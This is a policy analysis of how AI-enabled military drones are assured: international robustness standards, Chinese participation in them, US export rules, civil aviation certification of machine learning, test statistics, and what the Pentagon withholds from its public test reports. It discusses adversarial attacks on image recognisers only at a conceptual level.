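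A standard begins as a proposal from one of the committee's working groups, with an outline and a nominated editor. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records several such proposals, each of which went to a twelve-week ballot of national bodies. If the ballot succeeds, experts write a draft, countries comment and vote on successive versions, and the editor revises the text. Each full member has one vote, however many experts it sends. The process is slow. SC 42 agreed to ballot its standard on formal methods in October 2019, and ISO and IEC published it in August 2023.

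These are the documents most relevant to assurance:

| Document | Subject | Status | Country of editor or leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | Overview of trustworthiness | Published 2020 | United States |
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks: overview | Published 2021 | France |
| 24029-2 | Robustness: formal methods | Published 2023 | France |
| 24029-3 | Robustness: statistical methods | Draft; voting closed April 2026 | France |
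| TR 5469 | Functional safety: properties, risks and methods | Published 2024 | Japan and Italy |
| TS 22440 | Functional safety: requirements | In development; publication planned by 2028 | Italy |
| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published 2024 | China |
| TS 4213 | Measuring how well a model classifies | Published 2022; revision in development | China |

A technical report (TR) informs readers but imposes no requirements, and a technical specification (TS) is less settled than a full standard. ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), surveys threats and remedies but does not specify what levels of trustworthiness a system should reach.

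Functional safety concerns control systems whose failure could hurt people. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists three uses covered by the project that became TR 5469: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety systems that guard against faults in AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A conventional altitude limiter on a drone flown by AI is an example of the second.

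### What the robustness standard asks a developer to check

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. The second part of the 24029 series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to use them on neural networks. The developer first defines a domain, the set of inputs that the network has to handle, by listing attributes with limits. For face recognition, the limits might require a face to cover at least 40 by 40 pixels and be more than 70% visible. For a drone, the attributes might be height, camera angle and light.

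The developer then chooses among four properties:

- Stability means that the output stays the same throughout the domain. For a recogniser f, a picture x and a set D of permitted variations of x, it requires f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D. D might contain every rotation of the picture by up to 5 degrees.
- Sensitivity is how much the output varies. It suits networks that produce a number, such as an estimate g of a truck's distance. The developer sets a threshold τ and checks that |g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ in D.
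- Relevance is whether the right parts of the input have the most influence on the output. A vehicle recogniser should depend on features such as wheels. One that had learned to label anything on snow as a truck would fail.
- Reachability applies to networks that control something over many steps. The developer models how the surroundings respond to each action, then checks whether the system can ever enter a forbidden state, such as a collision between two aircraft.

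The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Suppose a very simple recogniser computes the margin m = 2a − 3b + 0.5 from two measurements of a picture, and labels the vehicle a truck whenever m is above zero. If a can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible margin is:

m = 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

This proves that the label is "truck" for every picture in the domain, including untested ones. If b can rise to 0.6, the lowest margin is −0.1, and the picture with a = 0.6 and b = 0.6 is a counterexample.

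Answers for larger networks can be inconclusive because exact calculation takes too much computing power. Abstract interpretation, which needs less, can follow the range of each intermediate value without tracking how the values are related. Suppose two values both equal a, which lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Their difference is always zero, but a method that uses only their ranges has to allow for any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can accumulate until the calculated range for the margin extends to both sides of zero, even though the true margin always stays on one side.

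The standard therefore affects engineering practice in detail. A developer who claims stability must state the domain, the possible outputs and the property, and may compare two networks only on the same task, domain and objective. Because experts may disagree about relevance, the standard recommends agreeing in advance how to resolve disputes, for instance by a vote. But the developer still chooses the domain, and a proof that covers rotations of 5 degrees is of little use for a drone that banks at 30 degrees.

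The draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is closer to ordinary testing. One of its methods measures how much performance drops between normal and difficult conditions. If a recogniser is right 97% of the time in clear weather and 80% in fog, the drop is 17 percentage points. The recogniser counts as robust if that drop is smaller than a threshold the organisation set beforehand. The draft doesn't specify the threshold, so an air force that allowed a drop of 20 points would pass this recogniser, while one that allowed only 10 would reject it.

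The draft also explains how to build pairs of test inputs that differ only in the condition under test, but it supplies no images. It recommends repeating the assessment when a network moves to hardware with different numerical precision, which is useful advice for any army adapting a recogniser to run on a drone.

### Presence and influence

China has a large presence in SC 42. More than 100 Chinese experts, roughly an eighth of the total, had registered by December 2025, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. They had led six of the committee's roughly 40 published documents and were leading five more.

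China also chairs the working group on computational approaches. SESEC says it chairs the group on data as well, but the committee's September 2025 list names an American, David Boyd, as that group's chair. Either the chair changed that autumn or one of the documents is wrong. Americans chair SC 42 and run its secretariat, and an Irish expert leads the group on trustworthiness, which develops the robustness series.

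These posts are only a rough guide to influence, because an editor prepares the text that everyone else reacts to but cannot settle it alone. No Chinese expert has edited a part of the 24029 series, but its draft third part requires users to measure performance with suitable metrics as described in TS 4213, whose development Chinese experts led. An American company that follows the robustness standard will therefore rely partly on Chinese work.

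A vote in October 2024 is better evidence. The working group on data proposed a standard for describing machine-learning models, with Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. The United States and Britain objected to holding a ballot and seven countries abstained, but the committee went ahead, and by December 2025 the project was under way with Chinese leadership. China had evidently won enough support to overcome American opposition. The American objection may have had little to do with China, though, because the United States also opposed ballots on three proposals with Indian editors at the same meeting.

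Chinese experts have also sought posts in drone standards work. China sent 29 experts to the November 2025 meeting of SC 42's parent committee in Chengdu, SESEC reports. A Chinese expert won re-election as head of the committee's advisory group on unmanned aircraft, and the committee decided to publish a Chinese-led report on trends in intelligent unmanned systems.

It is hard to tell how many of the Chinese participants in SC 42, the international AI standards committee, work for defence-linked institutions. The committee lists its officers by country rather than employer, and its working documents require an account. Companies under US export restrictions do take part. At a symposium in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei reported on progress in SC 42 to an audience that included officials from three government bodies, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026).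 This shows that Huawei follows the committee's work closely, but not that its engineers pass what they learn to the army.

### Use in China

China can adopt an international standard word for word, modify it, or write its own. For AI, it often borrows the international framework and writes the rest itself. GB/T 46347, a national standard from October 2025, provides a way to grade how well an organisation manages AI risks. SESEC found that China took the standard's description of the risk-management process from ISO/IEC 23894, an SC 42 standard, and added its own scoring system.

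GB/T 46347 is also the clearest link between SC 42 and China's arms industry. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs the Chinese counterpart of SC 42, has announced trial assessments in four sectors, including defence. If they go ahead, Chinese arms companies will apply a procedure derived partly from an international text. The main risks listed in the standard are discrimination, biased data, loss of privacy, deepfakes and information cocoons. An arms company could score well on these and still build a recognition system that mistakes buses for trucks.

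### Export rules for standards meetings

Under US rules, an American engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign company may be exporting it. This became a problem for standards work in 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei, a major participant in standards bodies, on its export-control list, the Entity List.

The department responded by loosening the rules in stages. *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces these stages from May 2019, when a temporary licence allowed certain dealings with Huawei on 5G standards. In June 2020, a rule let Americans release some low-level technology to Huawei in international standards work. In September 2022, the department extended this permission to every organisation on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues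 New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role*. It also added software and some cryptography to what could be released, according to WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published*.

The July 2024 rule went further by taking certain releases outside the export regulations altogether, rather than permitting them, if they serve a published standard or one the participants intend to publish, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024). SC 42 writes its standards for publication, so its meetings should generally meet that condition. An American could explain to a Huawei engineer why a robustness test gives misleading results, if the rule covers the technology and the explanation helps improve the draft. The rule would not cover the same conversation if the American were consulting privately for Huawei.

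Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards-related activity exemptions* (2024) describes the department's aim as serving both national security and commercial interests through greater American participation in standards work. The US government had in effect decided that leaving standards to others would do more harm than some disclosure to listed companies.

### Is this assurance sharing?

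SC 42 comes close to deliberate sharing because the US government knowingly allows the disclosures and a Chinese government body is a member. But engineers, rather than American officials, choose what to disclose. They mostly act on behalf of civilian employers and have commercial reasons to keep their worst failures private. SC 42 is therefore better described as an open channel that the US government has chosen to protect.

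Engineers who attend the meetings can learn the reasons behind a draft's recommendations, which the text may omit. For example, the draft on statistical methods includes a technique that estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter a network's decision. The draft recommends using it only to compare networks, never alone as an absolute measure of robustness, but does not explain why. An engineer who had heard the experts discuss this rule might know what had gone wrong when somebody broke it, and could judge whether the same danger applied to a military recogniser.

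The draft is easy to get without attending. ISO sold it for 67 Swiss francs, and the Greek standards body put it online in full. A seat therefore adds only the discussion, comments and personal contacts, and there is no public evidence of how much these have taught anyone about testing weapons.

In one civilian case, experts from Alibaba Cloud contributed to SC 42's China-led specification on the risks of generative AI and then used its framework for a Chinese national standard. They told colleagues that the specification's technical details were unlikely to suit China and that they would change them substantially. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first. The knowledge transferred was mainly the document's structure, much of which may have been Chinese to begin with.

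A military tester using the ISO/IEC 24029 series would still have to decide the thickest fog to test in and how many buses the recogniser is allowed to mistake for trucks, for example, and would have to supply the test images.

China may also come to rely less on foreign methods. At the Chinese committee's meeting in December 2025, Yang Lei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that China had historically taken its AI testing and evaluation methods from abroad but was moving towards developing them at home, along with its chips and models. Zhu, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, warns that national rivalry is fragmenting AI standards work and could reduce the role of ISO and IEC. If that happens, American engineers will have fewer chances to question the people who write China's tests.

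## Civil aviation guidance on machine learning as a guide for air forces

An arms company can ignore an ISO standard, but airlines cannot install new flight equipment until a regulator approves it. Aviation regulators must therefore decide what evidence about a trained model is good enough. They publish much of their reasoning, and any air force can read it. In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) submitted a summary of its approach to a conference of civil aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes China. It offered the summary as a set of reference points and invited the authorities to cooperate (EASA, 2026).

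### Why engineers can't trace a trained network

Airborne software normally follows DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators both accept. Suppose one requirement is that an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Programmers record which lines of code serve each requirement, so reviewers can spot requirements that no code meets and code that serves no requirement. Testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because untested lines may contain faults.

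Neither requirements tracing nor test coverage works as a check on a trained network. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links between requirements and implementation as "broken", because nobody can trace thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic to a higher-level requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every picture exercises all the neurons to some degree.

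Losing the ability to trace software is serious because regulators don't normally measure how often software fails. As EASA explains in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, they usually treat only hardware as subject to random failure, and rely on disciplined development to keep software errors rare. If engineers can't trace the software, regulators need another reason to trust it.

### Learning assurance, step by step

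EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, handle inputs it has not seen before, and be robust.

The developer first classifies the system by how much authority it has. Under EASA's scheme, a recogniser that only labels vehicles for a crew would be at Level 1A. One that suggested which vehicle to strike would be at 1B. One that attacked by itself, under a supervisor who could stop any action, would be at 2B. If nobody could override it, it would be at 3B. The system's highest capability determines its level, even if crews seldom use that capability.

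EASA next asks for two lists of intended operating conditions, one for the whole system and a more detailed one for the model. These conditions resemble the domain in the ISO/IEC robustness standard. The model's list might add image brightness and blur from vibration. The limits can depend on one another, so the maximum permitted height might be lower in haze. The model's limits can also be narrower than the aircraft's. If the drone can fly in fog but its recogniser can't be trusted there, the system has to detect fog and respond safely.

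These conditions determine what data the developer needs. EASA asks for written requirements on matters such as the pictures' origin, resolution and labelling. The data must be complete and representative. Five bands of height, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 60 combinations, and a collection that lacks any of them is incomplete. A collection that covers all 60 could still be unrepresentative if most of the pictures were taken on sunny days and most of the missions are flown in cloudy weather.

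Developers can fill gaps in their data with altered or synthetic images. They clean the data and check after each change that it still meets the requirements. Then they split it into separate sets for training, tuning and the final test, much as the Pentagon's manual requires. EASA may tolerate some overlap with the test set in less critical systems.

Training takes place on the ground, and the developer freezes the model before it flies. Records must link each version to its data and training run, so engineers can look for the cause of a later mistake. Developers who want credit for the reliability of the training process must also qualify the tools they used.

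Verification then measures the model's performance on independent data, including unusual conditions and small disturbances. EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a calculated limit on how much worse the model might do on new data. In general form:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + margin

The margin usually shrinks as data grows, and is larger for more flexible models. Useful margins are hard to calculate for large networks. EASA sponsored a research project, MLEAP, to study this problem and how to judge whether data is representative. The project's final report, EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposed a practical development pipeline.

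The developer also has to show that converting the model to run on the drone's own chip has not degraded it.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, descending from the aircraft's requirements to its components and rising again through tests of each level. A joint research project in 2020 adapted this into a W for machine learning, according to EASA. Its four strokes are:

1. Down: set the model's requirements, prepare the data and train the model.
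2. Up: verify the trained model on independent data.
3. Down: convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
4. Up: test the converted model, then the system and the aircraft around it.

### Where the rules stand

This guidance is not yet a settled set of rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). The agency had already proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, as the first step in turning its guidance into regulation. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). EASA's September summary of its recent work lists the first proposal but not the second.

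The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is preparing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard is still a draft, and its target is now 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*).

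The first edition of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It is also limited to functions no more critical than level C on aviation's software scale, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

The FAA has moved one project at a time. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and which the FAA treats as a research topic. The agency wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first. One was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, which was graded D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing regulations.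 Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list these kinds of evidence but not the scores the FAA accepted.

General US guidance may take longer. The FAA had no draft aircraft certification policy open for comment in late September 2026, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*. A US research report from June, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommended developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

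The FAA also worries that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on how well the finished model works. The agency would have applicants set requirements for the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and its behaviour outside its intended conditions, then show that the deployed system meets them. This approach could suit an air force that has adopted an open-weight model, because the air force can test the model but can't inspect how somebody else trained it.

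### What 300,000 tests can prove

Testing the finished model takes a great many tests if failures must be rare. Suppose the recogniser has the same probability p of making a mistake in every test, and the tests are independent. The chance of n tests without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

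p ≈ 3/n

An air force needs about 300,000 tests without a mistake to show that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. If it sees one mistake, it needs about 474,000 tests in all.

Engineers outside aviation often express such targets as safety integrity levels, which Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use as an example of a risk threshold. The last column applies the formula to the highest failure rate allowed at each level:

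| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean tests required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A recogniser that labels 20 of 950 buses as trucks is wrong about 2% of the time, which would put it in the lowest level.

Testers can easily overcount independent tests when they use video. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 300,000 frames in less than three hours, but successive frames of one bus are almost the same test. If the footage shows only 60 buses, the tester has closer to 60 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 5%.

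Even a test on 300,000 truly separate vehicles would not show how often the recogniser would fail in a war, because the enemy can choose the conditions. Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes the recogniser label a truck as a bus. A tester who tried 300,000 random patterns would have a 74% chance of missing all the bad ones, and would then report a failure rate below one in 100,000, which would be correct for random patterns. But an enemy who found a bad pattern by optimisation could paint it on every truck, and the recogniser might then fail every time.

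The failures also would not be independent, because once one painted truck has got past the drones, the enemy has a reason to paint the rest the same way. A better test is to have a skilled team search for paint patterns that fool the recogniser. If the team finds none in a month, the air force has learned something about how hard the recogniser is to fool, but it can't turn that result into a failure rate.

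### Why laboratory tests are not certification

AI laboratories already employ teams to attack their models. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argue that these exercises and the laboratories' general benchmarks do not amount to defence assurance.

In aviation type certification, a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Some researchers argue that, similarly, a language model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that it can help choose targets. Attacking a model to draw out harmful answers doesn't solve this problem, because whether a fault is dangerous depends on what the system is for.

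Khlaaf and Myers West also object to the way laboratories use the term "safety case". In safety engineering, somebody first decides how much risk is tolerable for a given use, and the safety case argues that the system stays within that limit. They criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for using a safety case to set the limit, which leaves the developer to decide how much risk is tolerable. They think public institutions should decide how many deaths are tolerable, and engineers should only measure the risk.

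Their argument about what laboratory tests can prove is convincing. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, for example, describe a model, and an air force would still need to test the system it built around that model. Their remedy of preserving established military standards is less complete. The FAA acknowledges that its guidance for conventional software is inadequate for learned systems, and military standards that rely on tracing requirements would have the same gap.

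Laboratory attacks also have an advantage over a fixed certification test, because the attackers can switch methods when one fails. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that capability evaluations can be useful when testers combine them with systematic safety analysis. An air force could include the results of such attacks in an assurance case for a particular drone.

### What an air force would have to add

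Much of learning assurance would apply to an armed drone with little change. An air force can define operating conditions, check its data, keep test pictures separate from the training data and repeat its tests on the drone's own chip. Civil and military work already overlaps here, since EUROCAE has a technical cooperation agreement with NATO and a partnership with the European Defence Agency (EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026)).

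Air forces need to pay much more attention to hostile action than civil guidance does. EASA's concept paper deals with deliberate corruption of training data, but the first edition of the joint standard leaves out information security, which the committee plans to cover in a separate report. Even good security would not stop an enemy from disguising a truck with paint, so an air force would have to add the enemy's likely tricks to its list of operating conditions and keep the list up to date.

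The civil grades of risk also fit weapons poorly. The FAA suggests that grade D may be enough for a small uncrewed aircraft's systems, even if their failure could cause a loss of control. That is reasonable if the main danger is a small drone crashing. If the same drone selects targets, a wrong label could lead to the deaths of a busload of people. On an airliner, a fault that could kill that many people would belong in grade A or B, beyond the limit of the joint standard. If the air force argues that a crew checks every label, it would need evidence that crews notice the mistakes.

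A safe response to failure is also harder to define for an armed drone. A civil system can often switch itself off and leave the pilot in control. A drone that holds its fire whenever it is unsure will hit fewer buses, but it may leave soldiers exposed to an attack. The air force therefore needs separate limits on how often the drone strikes buses and how often it misses trucks, and aviation documents are no help in choosing them.

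Finally, military missions change quickly. The FAA expects developers to assure each new version of a learned model, and notes that this limits how often they can update it. An air force that encounters a new camouflage pattern may want to retrain its recogniser within days. Strictly, the 300,000 clean tests apply only to the old model, so the new one would need its own. The air force could reuse the same pictures if the developers had never seen them, but it would also need pictures of the new camouflage, and at first it might have only a few.

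## What stays out of the open literature

The US armed forces publish much of their guidance on testing AI but withhold most of what they learn from the tests. The rules for what to withhold are public, so outsiders can work out what kinds of knowledge they are missing.

### How a test report is restricted

The strictest protection is classification, which makes information secret because its release could harm national security. Below it comes controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but which officials must still protect. Technical documents also carry one of six distribution statements. The Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023) gives their wording, which amounts to this:

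| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible office approves |

Classified documents can carry any statement except A.

Suppose a test squadron writes a 60-page report on the drone that must tell a truck from a bus. Fifty pages explain how the squadron chose the vehicles and calculated the error rates. Six list the conditions in which the recogniser mistook trucks for buses, and four describe a rival's decoys, based on secret intelligence. The squadron would have to classify the decoy pages. The pages on failures would probably count as vulnerability information, which can carry any statement from B to F, and the office that sponsored the tests might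 choose E. It might also restrict the scores for commercial rather than military reasons, because another category covers test results that could unfairly help or harm the manufacturer.

The fifty pages on method could be released to anyone, but only if somebody separates them from the rest of the report, because the strictest statement on any part applies to the whole document. Under the instruction, authors should put restricted material in a removable annex when they can, and reviewers must then clear the rest for Statement A. If the squadron sends its report to the Pentagon's technical library without a statement, the library automatically assigns Statement E, which can keep even a harmless test method from the public.

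Fundamental research at universities, by contrast, normally gets Statement A, except in rare cases where it might reveal how well a military system performs or expose manufacturing technology critical to defence. Engineering principles commonly taught in universities are not controlled. A paper on fooling image recognisers is therefore usually public, even though the results of using the same attack on a fielded drone are usually not published.

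None of the six statements covers foreign governments. An American official who wanted to give the restricted pages to China would need approval under separate disclosure rules.

### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" operational tests, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A drone that strikes only vehicles its crew has selected counts as semi-autonomous.

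The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI is more specific. Tests of whether a system can survive attack must cover evasion (including deceptive paint), corrupted training data, and attempts to extract information from the model. Testers should also help shape the purchase contract to secure access to the manufacturer's training data and the model's trained parameters. Without this access, they might have to take the manufacturer's results on trust. A foreign air force can copy this idea without knowing anything about American drones.

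Test results used to appear in the annual reports of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes assessments of many kinds of weapon. The office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years.

For 2021, the office issued two editions of its annual report. DOT&E's *FY 2021 Annual Report* page offers the public edition for download and links to a CUI edition that requires a military access card. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that details of testing delays for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, a Navy drone, and all performance details of an anti-radar missile appeared only in the restricted edition. Members of Congress objected, and a year later the office went back to publishing a report without CUI redactions,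 according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023).

### The evidence behind one drone

A commander deciding whether to field the drone would want at least seven kinds of evidence. The marks below are unofficial judgements based on public documents. A sensor signature is how a vehicle appears to a camera, radar or heat sensor.

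| Evidence | Mark | What outsiders can find | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Open | Procedures in the Department of Defense's manual and guidebook | How testers adapted them to this drone |
| Test software | Open | The JATIC and GARD tools | Scripts written for this drone |
| Sensor signatures | Partly open | Ordinary photographs; simulated radar pictures, such as those of Zhang and colleagues | Measured radar and heat signatures of military vehicles |
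| Enemy decoys | Partly open | Reports of decoys already in use, such as the Radionavigation Laboratory's on striped trucks | Decoys that a rival is saving for a war |
| Failure records | Closed | A few leaked figures, such as Bloomberg's for Maven | The conditions in which this recogniser fails |
| Acceptance thresholds | Closed | The measures that the Department of Defense's manual requires | The scores needed to pass |
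| Results of simulated attacks | Closed | The same manual's requirement to carry out attacks | Which attacks worked |

Even Pentagon testers have trouble getting the partly open items. DOT&E wants test ranges to have more movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys.

Releasing acceptance thresholds could help a rival's forces in the field. If a rival knew that the air force would accept a recall of 80%, it could expect about one truck in five to escape recognition and plan its convoys accordingly. The rival's own testers would learn little from the figure, because the right threshold depends on the mission. Older thresholds may also be a poor guide to current ones, because the Pentagon replaced its process for setting weapon requirements in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

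A rival could use the closed items mainly to attack the drone. The exception is any record of where testers' predictions went wrong. If the recogniser passed its trials and then mistook buses for trucks in service, testers in any country could learn from an account of what the trials had missed.

### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts at DOT&E that he expected to save $300 million a year. The cuts reduced the office's civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office also lost its senior civilian deputies. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that these deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes,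 according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after several years between 237 and 266, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or been cancelled, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The Pentagon isn't keeping such shortfalls secret, because it doesn't know about them either.

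On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine "disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

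It is reasonable to worry about what separate reports reveal when combined. One report might mention that a drone's camera performs badly in haze, and another that its radar often breaks down. Someone who read both could work out when trucks are less likely to be detected. AI makes it much easier to search 25 years of reports for such combinations.

But the removal does little to keep the old reports from rivals. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports that the files were still at their original addresses on 17 August, and it has published links to them. Restricting future reports would be more effective but might be illegal. POGO points to one law requiring an unclassified annual report and another requiring the Pentagon to post such reports online. An official wouldn't tell Responsible Statecraft whether the Pentagon planned to restrict future reports. Senator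 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth for answers by 26 August, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

### How to estimate what nobody outside can read

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and counting how many of a second catch have tags. The same arithmetic can work for secrets. Suppose public reports describe 90 faults in a weapon. A leaked document describes 40, of which 30 were already public. If the leak is a fair sample of all the faults that testers know about, three quarters of those faults are public, and the total is about:

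90 × 40 / 30 = 120

About 30 faults were therefore secret before the leak. But a leak is rarely a fair sample. Material the government guards less closely is easier to leak, so the method probably underestimates the total.

One leak allowed a rough comparison of this kind. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial 'controlled' tester report* (2022) describes how reporters obtained the restricted edition of the 2021 test report and compared it with the public one. The public edition had notes marking omissions for 22 programmes, but the restricted edition had CUI material on 58, so anyone counting the notes would have missed 36. Most of the restricted material on the F-35 fighter, however, had already appeared in earlier reports or congressional hearings, and it included basic facts such as which weapons the aircraft carries.

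The number of restrictions therefore didn't reliably show how much new knowledge they protected, at least for the F-35. The comparison doesn't cover classified files, which may contain much more. Even Dan Grazier, the POGO analyst who criticised the omissions, accepted that the F-35's radar signature and specific cybersecurity weaknesses should stay secret.

A researcher might also be able to count restricted reports on AI testing without reading them, because the Department of Defense tells authors to write titles, abstracts and keywords for the widest possible distribution. DOT&E's annual report lists one, for the Senate Armed Services Committee, on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, and records it as complete but doesn't include its findings. Titles alone wouldn't show whether the reports contain anything civilian researchers don't already know.

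Better evidence that militaries hold valuable unpublished findings would be a declassified report describing a test method that civilian researchers discovered only later. Testimony from people who have tested models both for the Pentagon and in a civilian laboratory would also help. If they said the military tests routinely found faults that published tests missed, it would be hard to argue that the open literature contains most of what matters.

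### Perhaps there is little to hide

Several Pentagon documents suggest that its methods for testing AI are immature. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Its 2025 guidebook states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and leaves the testing of generative AI to a later edition. The developmental test office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

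DOT&E's previous annual report found that testers also lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against technologies such as AI, according to Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*. The March 2026 report still calls for more expertise in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI systems. DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in only 16 of the 26 evaluations where it assessed adequacy, although these covered weapons of all kinds. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's weapon-testing policies, including wider use of digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of them.

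These admissions are not conclusive. Testers who want a larger budget have a reason to stress what they lack, and a general manual lags behind the best programmes. Maven's engineers may have learned a great deal from years of mistakes without writing any of it into public guidance. Good unpublished work is also more likely to exist on the drone's recogniser than on a chatbot, because the recogniser learns from labelled examples, and the manual describes this kind of AI as the most mature area for testing.

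The Pentagon probably has many secret records about particular systems but few secret methods of testing them. An American official who offered to share unpublished test methods with China might therefore have fewer to share than people would expect given the secrecy.

### The Chinese side

Much less is known about what China's armed forces withhold. China seems to have no public counterpart to the American distribution rules, DOT&E's annual reports or GAO's audits. Outsiders have to rely on procurement notices and military journals, which don't show how a Chinese test unit decides that a recogniser has passed.

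American guidance is easy to find in China. A Chinese document site lists the Department of Defense's guidebook under a Chinese title, though this isn't evidence that anyone in the Chinese army uses it.

China might have as little unpublished research as the United States, and for the same reason. But Americans have no Chinese audit they can check to confirm this, while Chinese officers can read in GAO's public reports that the Pentagon's testers are short of staff and expertise.

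## Whether assurance practice can be learned from publications

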